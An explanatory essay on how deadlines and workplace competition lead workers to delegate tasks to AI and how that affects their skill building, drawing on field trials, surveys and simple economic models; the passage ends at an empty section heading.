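# How competition and deadlines push workers to delegate to AI, and what this does to their skills

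## What is delegation to AI, and how do workers build skill?

Delegation to AI means handing a task, or the thinking in it, to an AI system and using the result with little independent work. An accountant delegates when she asks a chatbot for a reconciliation and files what comes back, and a programmer delegates when he describes a feature and accepts the code. Delegating can save time, but it worries people who study work and learning, because doing a task often gives the worker practice as well as producing something for the employer.

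Suppose a junior analyst at an investment firm has a report due tonight on why a retailer's profits fell. She builds the spreadsheet herself. Her total doesn't match the company's, and she spends an hour finding out that the retailer changed how it accounts for its shop leases. Her colleague gives a similar set of accounts to an AI system, asks for a finished report, skims it, sends it off and does the same for a second company. Their manager counts one finished report from her and two from her colleague.

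The count is accurate, and the colleague may well be the more useful employee tonight. But the analyst has learned something about leases that she will recognise in the next set of accounts, and her colleague has had no occasion to learn it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) uses separate notation for output and skill. Y is the immediate output. K₀ and K₁ are what a person can do without the tool before and after a period of using it, including after a delay and on unfamiliar problems. The change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, which can't be worked out from Y. Tonight Y is 1 for the analyst and 2 for her colleague, while ΔK is probably small and positive for her and close to zero for him.

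Skill here means what a person can do without AI. Crowston and Bolici use a broader definition in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, also counting writing prompts, judging the output and editing it as skills, and someone who gets good at those has learned something. The narrow definition is still the useful one here because it covers what a worker must rely on when the system is down or has made a mistake that somebody needs to catch.

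### Delegating, revising and asking

Workers often use AI without delegating to it. The analyst could have asked an AI system how lease accounting works and then fixed the spreadsheet herself. She could also have asked it to draft the report, then checked the draft against the accounts and rewritten the parts she disagreed with. Her colleague, who sent off the AI's output as he received it, delegated the whole job.

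Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recorded the screens of 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Four participants asked the assistant for the code, pasted it in and moved on. Another four began with a question or two but ended up handing over all the writing. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and resolved their many errors on their own. Two let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood what they had pasted. Until they started asking those questions, they looked almost exactly like the delegators. The groups are very small and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results are best read as a description of behaviour.

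Fortune (2026) reported a similar split among consultants. "Cyborgs" worked back and forth with the AI continuously, "centaurs" used it selectively and kept control of the analysis, and "self-automators" handed the work over to it.

It is hard to say whether revising an AI's draft counts as delegation. In *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) divide work with AI into framing the problem, prompting, interpreting the output and verifying it, and they argue that verifying largely determines whether the person learns anything. On that view, someone who asks why the draft blames the leases, and investigates, is still doing much of the analyst's work, while someone who only tidies the prose has delegated it. They also expect time pressure and fatigue to reduce checking, and workplaces that reward speed to reduce it further, especially among novices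 who are afraid of looking incompetent. Their argument is theoretical, with some early support from 16 interviews with university staff and students who write research software with AI. One interviewee left the code alone unless the results failed "a sniff test". Another used AI only when nothing else worked or "if this problem is an emergency".

### Learning by doing, and forgetting

Learning by doing means acquiring a skill through real tasks, and much of it seems to happen when a task goes wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute what participants learned without AI to the errors they had to resolve. Fan connects this to what psychologists call desirable difficulties. Practice that feels harder because the learner has to recall, monitor and correct often leaves more durable knowledge than practice that goes smoothly. The analyst learned from the hour she lost, so an AI system that saves her the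 hour also takes away that learning, unless she goes back to work through the problem herself.

Some difficult work doesn't build skill, though. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes the reasoning that builds a doctor's ability from duplicated information, needless paperwork and poorly designed screens, which a hospital can remove without loss. If the analyst had spent her hour retyping figures from a PDF, she could have delegated that to AI without becoming a worse analyst.

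*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a 2026 study of long-run practice, treats delegation by a learner as letting AI solve a practice problem. What the learner has skipped is clear enough there, because schools and training courses label their exercises. Firms seldom label any work as practice. Writing a report that is due tonight is also practice for the worker, but the deadline applies only to the finished report.

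*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning through AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading, research and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, developers had stopped asking senior colleagues about syntax or which library to choose because AI already answered those questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. One developer said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". These are impressions, and people can both overestimate and underestimate their own learning.

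Medical writers use "deskilling" for the decline of a skill through lack of practice, and "never-skilling" for the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Greengrass adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the AI's errors or biases into later reasoning. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling because there are earlier assessments to compare with. A never-skilled worker has no better past performance on record. Deskilling also has a remedy that is simple in principle, which is to bring back the practice. The same paper observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, and that the harm comes from many such acts accumulating. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, raise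 the possibility that people don't notice the effect on their skills.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) puts practice and forgetting into a single model. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the two losses are related. Let θ be a worker's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of tasks that the worker delegates. Each month,

change in θ = 0.1 × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − p(θ − 0.2)]

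The first term is the skill gained from tasks the worker does alone, which is larger when there is more left to learn. The second is the drift from delegated tasks towards 0.2, the skill level that remains without any practice. Skill stops changing when θ = 1 − 0.8p, so someone who delegates a quarter of the work settles at 0.8, and someone who delegates three quarters settles at 0.4.

An expert who starts at a skill level of 0.9 and delegates three quarters of her tasks falls to about 0.54 after a year and is still declining toward 0.4. A beginner who starts at 0.2 and delegates the same share rises to about 0.34, also approaching 0.4. If he had delegated only a quarter of his tasks, he would have reached about 0.63. A test would show that the expert has deskilled, but the beginner has improved every month, so his manager has no obvious reason to worry.

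In the original model, how much workers rely on the AI also depends on how their results compare with the AI's. If their skill falls, the AI looks better by comparison, and delegating again looks more sensible than it did before. Only measurement can establish how fast real people learn and forget.

### An older worry

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, traces concern about deskilling back to the factory machinery of the late 19th century. Crowston and Bolici discuss office work, citing studies of computing from 1960 onwards. By 1977 researchers were describing clerical jobs that had become like factory jobs, with the work divided into ever smaller pieces. In much of this literature, "deskilling" means changing a job so that a less skilled person can do it. This is different from a person losing ability, although one can lead to the other.

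Automation has made some jobs more skilled and eroded workers' skills in others. Crowston and Bolici cite a paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where automation gave production workers control over more of the process and their jobs came to require more skill. At another company, accounting software did so much that the accountants, and the firm as a whole, could no longer carry out one accounting process without it. This loss disrupted the firm when it replaced the software with a less automated package.

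The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Engineers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the machinery and take over in an emergency. By then something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average, but he has spent months watching the process instead of controlling it. A practised operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions. One who is out of practice may set it swinging around the target, then struggle to tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings.

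Bainbridge argues that watching an automated system doesn't keep an operator competent, because the knowledge he needs develops only through use and feedback. She adds that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems of her day, and there was some concern that those systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would have no chance to acquire. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training operators, because they so rarely need human intervention. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift when management was absent.

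Parts of Bainbridge's argument don't apply well to office work. Her operators might have had minutes to respond, while an analyst with a wrong report often has until morning and can ask a colleague. Her claims that people lose skills they don't use, and that newcomers can't inherit those skills, apply better because they don't depend on speed. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

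### How many workers use AI

The most useful regular measure for the United States is Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker, which surveys a random sample of employed adults. As of August 2026, 16% of employees used AI in their role every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was much higher in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%) than in the other seven industries (8% to 17%). The analyst and her colleague therefore work in one of the industries that use AI most.

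A larger survey gave consistent results. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a poll of 38,375 adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The 9% of workers who said AI saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

These figures measure use, so they put only a loose upper limit on delegation. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. This suggests that most of them haven't stopped thinking, though self-reported effort is weak evidence. The closest thing to a count of delegation comes from the records of a large AI assistant. Fan cites an analysis in which the most common pattern, at 32.6% of conversations, was directive, meaning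 that the user handed over a task and received an output. Coursework made up about one conversation in eight on such a platform, so the figure isn't purely about employment. It also doesn't show whether users checked the results.

### From pressure to lost skill

The concern is that deadlines and competition with colleagues push workers to delegate more tasks to AI. Those tasks would have given them practice, so without them workers would lose some of their ability to work without AI, or never develop it. The harm would appear later, or fall on someone who had no part in the decision, such as a client, the next employer or a junior who has nobody left to train them.

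Any of these steps can fail. A hurried worker may keep a task because explaining it to an AI system and checking the answer would take longer than doing it. The delegated task may have been one that taught nothing, such as retyping, or the worker may use the saved time for harder problems and gain more skill than they lose. Checking the AI's work closely may also preserve much of the learning. And if AI becomes reliable enough, the lost skill may never be needed again. The steps also need separate evidence. An experiment can find that people who delegate learn less without showing that deadlines made them delegate. A survey of rushed employees doesn't measure what they have forgotten.

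Competition makes one worker's choice depend on another's. If the colleague who finished two reports gets the promotion, the analyst has a reason to delegate to AI as he did, even if she would rather they both did the work by hand. In a prisoner's dilemma, the harmful choice is best for each person whatever the others do. Whether this situation is one depends on how the firm rewards its workers and on whether the colleague really produces more.

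## Do colleagues who delegate more really produce more?

Colleagues who delegate more usually do produce more, at least in output that an employer can count. In most trials, people with access to AI finish somewhat more tasks than people without it, or finish them somewhat faster. Their employers may gain less than this, because the counts leave out quality and the time that colleagues spend fixing the work.

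A manager who compares the analyst with her faster colleague can't tell how much of the difference comes from AI. The colleague may have been faster before he used it, or he may cover easier companies. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who can use the tool. But it measures the effect of having access to AI, rather than of delegating to it. People with access delegate some tasks, revise the AI's work on others and ignore it for the rest.

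### Trials at work

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a four-week trial in early 2024 at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, involving 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. The company gave about half of them an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the agent could send with one click, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant identified problems 8.2% (3.2 seconds) faster, and their chats were 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose slightly, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, which is one reason the average effect is small.

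Other studies of the same period found larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an assistant in stages, though not at random. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises three field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks on average when they had a coding assistant. It also cites an experiment with 758 management consultants, who completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on the kinds of task that suited AI.

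These gains are respectable but fall far short of the doubled output of the analyst's colleague. The measurements are also old. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes in a May survey report that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, before AI became much better at working on its own.

### METR's two trials of experienced developers

In the best-known trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment by METR, which randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers did these tasks in projects they already worked on. They had forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The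 trial ran from February to June 2025, so its result is now dated and applies to early tools used by people who knew their code very well.

A February follow-up, METR (2026), used newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

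METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than this. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, so the trial left out some of the tasks on which delegation saves the most time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a hint that, even among the remaining tasks, the speedup was larger where developers expected AI to help most. It was 6% overall and 12% on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially.

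However, developers might refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't make them much faster. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers may dislike working without AI because it is more tiring, whether or not it is slower. One compared it to crossing the city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

### Comparing heavy and light users

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Managers therefore often have users and non-users in the same job, and may be tempted to compare them.

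The most careful comparison of this kind comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed engineers there for about four months after the company introduced AI agents that carry out programming tasks semi-autonomously. They counted merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to shared code. They compared early adopters with colleagues who never used the agents, and estimated that the early adopters merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

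They then compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between people, but the paper acknowledges that tasks may also be easier in weeks of heavy use. The 50% therefore can't be taken as what an engineer would gain by delegating every day.

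At Microsoft, engineers who already produced a lot of code were more likely to try the AI agents and to keep using them. At Alibaba, newer workers and those with lower ratings used the assistant more. A manager who compared heavy and light users would probably overstate the benefit of AI at Microsoft and understate it at Alibaba. All three researchers on the Microsoft study work for Microsoft, which sells these tools, and they acknowledge that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

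Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, gives a reason to take that warning seriously. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests on the public site GitHub, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median pull request was merged within half an hour. A count of merged pull requests therefore mostly measures what programmers accepted from themselves and their AI tools. Microsoft's internal projects may well have stricter review.

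Hua also used a natural experiment. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, a strong AI model, for 19 days, and most of its users switched to a weaker one. Access to the stronger model raised the share of their pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. More than nine in ten were merged anyway, so the share had little room to rise. Because the comparison is between a stronger and a weaker model, it doesn't show whether AI helps at all.

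### Why the gains look larger than they are

One reason is that people overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 401 people to predict how long short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or editing a text. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with an AI chatbot. The predictions were accurate for people working alone, but people with AI took about 58 seconds longer than predicted. The forecasters had expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but overall it saved no time.

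AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. But on one logic problem it added nearly two minutes, largely because people had to read and understand a long-winded answer. The chatbot replied in about three seconds, so people spent almost all the time writing the request and dealing with the response. Yet they rated their mental effort 0.61 points lower with AI on a seven-point scale, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake ease for speed. The tasks were small and the model, GPT-4o, was already old, so the experiment doesn't show that delegating a day's programming saves no time. It does help explain why someone might delegate a two-minute job they could do just as quickly by hand.

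Counts are also a poor measure of whether the work was worth doing. In METR's May survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken much longer but doesn't matter much to the project. Heavier users reported larger gains, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so keen users may be overrepresented.

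Workers can get faster with AI while the quality of their work falls, so a manager who tracks only speed may wrongly conclude that they have improved. At Alibaba, the top fifth of agents by previous ratings became faster with the assistant, but their ratings fell and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent longer away from each chat, attending to other customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the most skilled agents.

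Finally, other people may have to deal with the bad work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. Bugs may have started from a low level, so this doesn't establish that the harm outweighed the benefits. It does suggest that developers benefit from merging extra code while reviewers do much of the resulting work.

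Outside programming, the best-known evidence is about "workslop", a term MacLellan (2025) reported in Fortune for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, based on a survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40% of US desk workers said they had received some in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes. Recipients estimated losing 1 hour and 56 minutes per incident. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if the problem looks expensive. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and nobody checked their guesses. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 workers in one place and 1,004 in another.

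Suppose, though, that the estimate of 116 minutes lost per bad report is about right, and that delegating saves the analyst's colleague 40 minutes on each report. Since 40 is roughly a third of 116, the firm saves time overall as long as fewer than about one report in three is bad. But the colleague benefits however many are bad, unless someone traces the repairs back to him.

### A contest between two kinds of effort

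Even if a manager could count only good work, she might still misjudge who is competent. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest, such as one for promotion, in which an employer ranks workers by their output but can't see how they produced it. Workers divide their effort between two kinds of work. Creative effort means framing problems and using judgement, and it brings experts a higher return. Mechanistic effort means applying known rules, as in writing standard code or summarising case law. Its return is the same for everyone, and AI raises it. The employer wants creative effort but can reward only output.

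In the simplest version of the model,

output = θa + γb

where θ is the worker's expertise, a is creative effort, γ is the strength of AI and b is mechanistic effort. Effort costs the worker (a + b)²/2. Output has some value to the worker even without a contest, through pay or reputation, and the model sets this at 1 per unit. Because the two kinds of effort are interchangeable here, each worker puts everything into whichever pays more. Someone whose θ is below γ does only mechanistic work. He maximises γb − b²/2, which gives b = γ. Someone whose θ is above γ does only creative work and chooses a = θ.

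We now add a promotion for the top-ranked worker. In the full model, the promotion's effect on effort depends on what rivals do. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it raises the value of each extra unit of output from 1 to 1.5, so everyone's best effort rises by half.

| Strength of AI (γ) | Worker's expertise (θ) | Effort without the contest | Effort in the contest | Output in the contest |
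|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1, mechanistic | 1.5, mechanistic | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2, creative | 3, creative | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3, mechanistic | 4.5, mechanistic | 13.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3, mechanistic | 4.5, mechanistic | 13.5 |

With the weaker AI, the less able worker produces 0.5 units of output from an hour of creative effort and 1 from an hour of mechanistic effort. When competition gives him a reason to work harder, he therefore puts every extra hour into mechanistic work. Qiu and colleagues call this performance manipulation, which means that the contest increases mechanistic effort but not creative effort. It need not involve cheating, and he may not even move up the ranking, which is how such a contest can become a collective-action problem. The expert also works harder, but puts the extra effort into creative work, as the employer wanted.

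With the stronger AI, even the expert does better by giving up creative work. Both workers now produce 13.5, much more than before, so the manager can't tell from their output which one is the expert. Economists call this pooling. Qiu and colleagues prove more generally that when AI is weak enough, better workers always produce more, and when it is strong enough, everyone produces the same. In between, the less able workers all produce the same amount while the experts still stand out. The weaker AI in the table is an intermediate case, because workers with expertise of 0.2 and 0.8 would both produce 1.5.

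How far this applies to a real office depends on how the two kinds of effort combine. In another version of the paper's model, both kinds have steeply diminishing returns, so the first hour of either is very productive. Competition then makes everyone do more of both, and nobody manipulates. The paper recommends larger rewards for top performers to encourage creative effort, but in the simple version above, a larger prize would only make the less able worker do more mechanistic work.

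AI also probably doesn't help everyone equally. Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without AI. The ability to get useful answers out of the AI, filter them and check them predicted who gained most from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. So a manager may still learn something from a worker's output with AI, but partly about how well the worker uses AI rather than the ability she thinks she is measuring.

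### The test on Kaggle

Qiu and colleagues tested parts of the model on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. They collected nearly 1,500 public scripts by contestants in 28 contests held between 2010 and 2021. They then used a language model to count each script's creative techniques, such as extracting the title "Doctor" from passengers' names as a clue to age and status, and its mechanistic ones, such as taking the logarithm of a variable.

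Contestants whom Kaggle ranks as experts scored 3.6 points higher than others on a 100-point scale. Their scripts used 0.41 more creative techniques than those of other contestants in the same contest; the average was about 0.9. The number of mechanistic techniques didn't differ significantly. This fits the prediction that ability can be judged from output when AI is weak.

All of these contests took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they can't show what generative AI does to output or effort. These data therefore don't test the prediction about strong AI, the one that matters most to employers today. The measures are rough as well. Kaggle bases its expert rank on how popular a person's shared code is, and only 126 of the scripts came from experts. When a more capable language model rechecked the techniques labelled creative, it gave 63% of them the same label.

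### When output reveals competence

The experiment by Cruces and colleagues comes closer to testing that prediction. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem in a reply to their boss, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Without AI, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.139. In a follow-up without AI immediately afterwards, the people who had just used it showed a gap of 0.200. The follow-up was a different test, so the sizes aren't directly comparable, and education is only a rough stand-in for skill. Still, AI closed most of the gap on the main task without removing the difference in what people could do on their own.

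In the same results, AI raised the average score of the less educated group by 1.242 standard deviations, which put them well above the more educated people who worked without it, at 0.548. A manager who didn't know who had used AI would have wrongly judged the less educated group more capable. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant also did well whether or not they put much effort into the task themselves.

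A manager can still infer competence from work that is much better than what AI would produce for anyone who asked. In the table, an output of 6 with the weaker AI can only have come from an expert, while an output of 1.5 shows only that the worker's expertise is below 1. She can also learn something from later results, such as whether a customer comes back or a colleague has to rewrite the code, if she can trace them to the right person. Counting how much AI each worker uses wouldn't help, because workers can easily inflate that number.

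She can't infer much about ability from routine reports, even good ones. The colleague's two reports may be worth twice as much to the firm tonight as the analyst's one, and that can be a fair reason to pay him more. But if AI could have written them, they are a poor reason to put him in charge of checking other people's accounts. The analyst's single report doesn't show that she is less able either, since she may just have written it without AI. As AI improves, anyone can hand in more of the work that used to distinguish an expert.

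## How do deadlines change what people hand to AI?

There is experimental evidence that a tight deadline makes AI more useful compared with working alone. It is less certain that deadlines make people delegate more. Some workers say they lack the time to think about what AI gives them, but a study that tracked students' requests to AI weekly found no clear rise in delegation around deadlines.

### Why a deadline favours a passable answer

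Suppose the analyst could write a better report than the AI. She may still delegate it if she badly needs the time for something else. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models this choice for students writing essays. In a simplified version, someone delegates when

ωA + v > ωH − c

Here A is the quality of the AI's work, H is the quality of what the person would produce by hand, and ω is the reward for each point of quality. The value of the recovered time is v. The last term, c, is the cost of the effort, minus the value to that person of what they would learn from it. Rearranging gives

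H − A < (v + c)/ω

so the right-hand side is the largest drop in quality that the person will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst's report is worth 8 points and the AI's is worth 6, with ω and c both equal to 1. On a quiet evening, her recovered time is worth 0.5, so she would accept a drop of up to 1.5 points. Delegating would mean a drop of 2, so she writes the report herself. If a second report is due in the morning, the time might be worth 2. She would then accept a drop of up to 3 points, so she delegates, even though the lesson about leases is worth as much to her as before.

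A deadline can also lower H. With one hour left, her own report might reach only 5 points, which would make the AI's report better. Checking also becomes less worthwhile, because finding a mistake minutes before the deadline doesn't help much if she has no time to correct it.

A higher reward for quality makes her less willing to delegate. If ω doubles to 2, she accepts a drop of only 1.5 points even with the second report due, so she writes the first one herself. Deadlines should therefore matter most in jobs where the manager counts reports without reading them closely.

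### An experiment with 10 and 30 minutes

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to play a city council member. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

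About half of the participants had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people had taken 20 minutes on average. Zhi and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to have access to a chatbot loaded with all the documents for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document and judgement about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. A language model graded the essays, and its scores agreed well with those of a researcher who graded 100 of them by hand. After the task, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could from memory, earning up to one point per document.

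| When AI was available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had AI throughout scored 0.74 points more than people who never had it, but with 30 minutes they scored 1.05 points less. These gaps are roughly 0.25 and 0.36 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of about 2.9 points estimated from the standard errors. The gaps were slightly larger for people who had AI only in the first third.

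The effect of AI access depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001), although none of these four gaps is statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore good evidence that time pressure makes early access to AI more valuable, but weaker evidence that AI makes essays worse when there is plenty of time.

Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised the average score by 3.01 points among people without AI, but by only 1.22 among people who had it throughout. In the 30-minute group with constant access, the chatbot's answers contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, but people's essays contained only 4.42. Their essays had hardly any more arguments that weren't in the chatbot's answers than the 10-minute group's did, and they opened fewer documents while writing than people without AI.

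Zhi and colleagues suggest that starting with AI had tied these people to their first thoughts. A participant in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) described something similar. When asked what they would do with more time, they talked about building a mental map of the problem and added, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

The recall results are more relevant to learning. With 30 minutes, people who had AI throughout remembered about one document fewer than people without it, a significant difference of 0.6 standard deviations. With 10 minutes, people remembered about two documents with or without AI. At least in this task, then, delegating to AI reduced recall when people had enough time to learn, but made little difference under severe time pressure.

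It also mattered when people had access to AI. With 30 minutes to write, people who had it only at the end wrote essays that were as good as those written without it, and less one-sided. This gives some support to policies that ask staff to work alone before consulting AI. With 10 minutes, people who had AI only at the end got the lowest scores of any group, and 38% of them said they had made little or no use of the chatbot. Workers who are short of time and want help from AI therefore have a reason to start with it.

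The study took place in a single session, and its recall test measured what participants remembered of seven documents a few minutes later, not their skill over months. Participants received a flat $4 or $8, and nobody was going to question them about their decision the next day. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a current one might write a better essay than most people can in 30 minutes. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with their access to AI, so they may not have noticed any effect.

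### Do people delegate more when time is short?

The experiment can't directly show how deadlines change what people hand to AI, because the researchers decided who had AI and when. The closest it has to a measure of choice is participants' later reports of how they used AI. Among those with AI throughout, 26% of the 10-minute group said they had put its content straight into their essays, compared with at most 13.5% of the 30-minute group. But among those who had AI in the first third, the figure was slightly higher in the 30-minute group (23.5% against 20.5%).

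The pattern was more consistent for checking. In both groups, a larger share of people mainly used AI to confirm facts or clear up uncertainties when they had 30 minutes (35% to 38%) than when they had less time (21% to 28%). The groups were small and described their own behaviour, but the results fit the idea that time pressure reduces checking.

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, collected 962 prompts from 105 first-year students on a software engineering course at the University of Sydney. The course allowed AI and taught students how to use it. They classed a prompt as delegation if the student passed on a task without adding any constraints, breakdown of the problem or evidence of their own. Delegation made up 19.8% of prompts in weeks with a quiz, assignment or demonstration due, and 13.3% in other weeks.

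A few students who sent many prompts in deadline weeks could have produced this apparent deadline effect. After Shakiba and Chaffey accounted for which prompts came from the same student, the odds of delegation were 28% higher in deadline weeks, with an interval from 7% lower to 75% higher. Of the 27 students who kept the most regular records, 12 delegated a larger share of their prompts in deadline weeks, eight a smaller share and seven the same. How students used AI was more clearly related to the stage of the project than to deadlines.

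The interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect, and the data may understate it. Students chose which conversations to submit, and someone who pasted in a whole assignment the night before might leave that conversation out. But AI use can also surge before a date for reasons other than time pressure. For example, workers with a monthly usage quota may hurry to meet it in the last few days.

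Evidence from workplaces is mostly self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at work at least weekly. The workers described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, for instance by checking the answer against another source.

Of the 319, 44 mentioned lack of time when asked why they had or hadn't. One was a sales representative who had to reach a daily quota or risk losing the job, and so didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". In the model, this person's v is very high, and the employer seems to reward quantity much more than quality.

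More participants gave trust in the AI, or reliance on it, as an explanation (83) than lack of time. 55 thought the task too trivial to need much thought, and 58 had trouble judging the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped those 58. Only 13 said they thought critically to improve their own skills. Participants answered in their own words, so the counts include only the reasons that came to mind and probably understate how many workers were short of time. We also can't tell from them whether the same people would have checked more under a looser deadline.

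The trade press has widely repeated a claim that managers under intense time pressure are more likely to suffer "epistemic de-skilling", meaning that they lose knowledge-related abilities because they outsource too much of their thinking to AI (e.g. HR Dive, 2026). The claim comes from *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, which Lindebaum, Balasubramanian, Ashraf and Haack published in the Academy of Management Review. "Phronesis" is the practical wisdom that managers build through experience. As its title indicates, the paper proposes a model of how this might happen, so its claim about time pressure is a hypothesis that needs testing.

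Lindebaum told Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, that people under time pressure are tempted by the "quick fix" AI offers. He gave the example of a manager who asks a chatbot how to solve a problem instead of talking to the people involved. The manager gets an answer sooner but doesn't find out what those people know.

According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, the researchers expect managers to think harder about AI's answers when they know they will have to justify their decisions. This is similar to raising ω in the model above. A manager may also have to justify a decision made under a deadline, and neither the theory nor the survey shows which pressure would have the stronger effect.

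### Where the saved time goes

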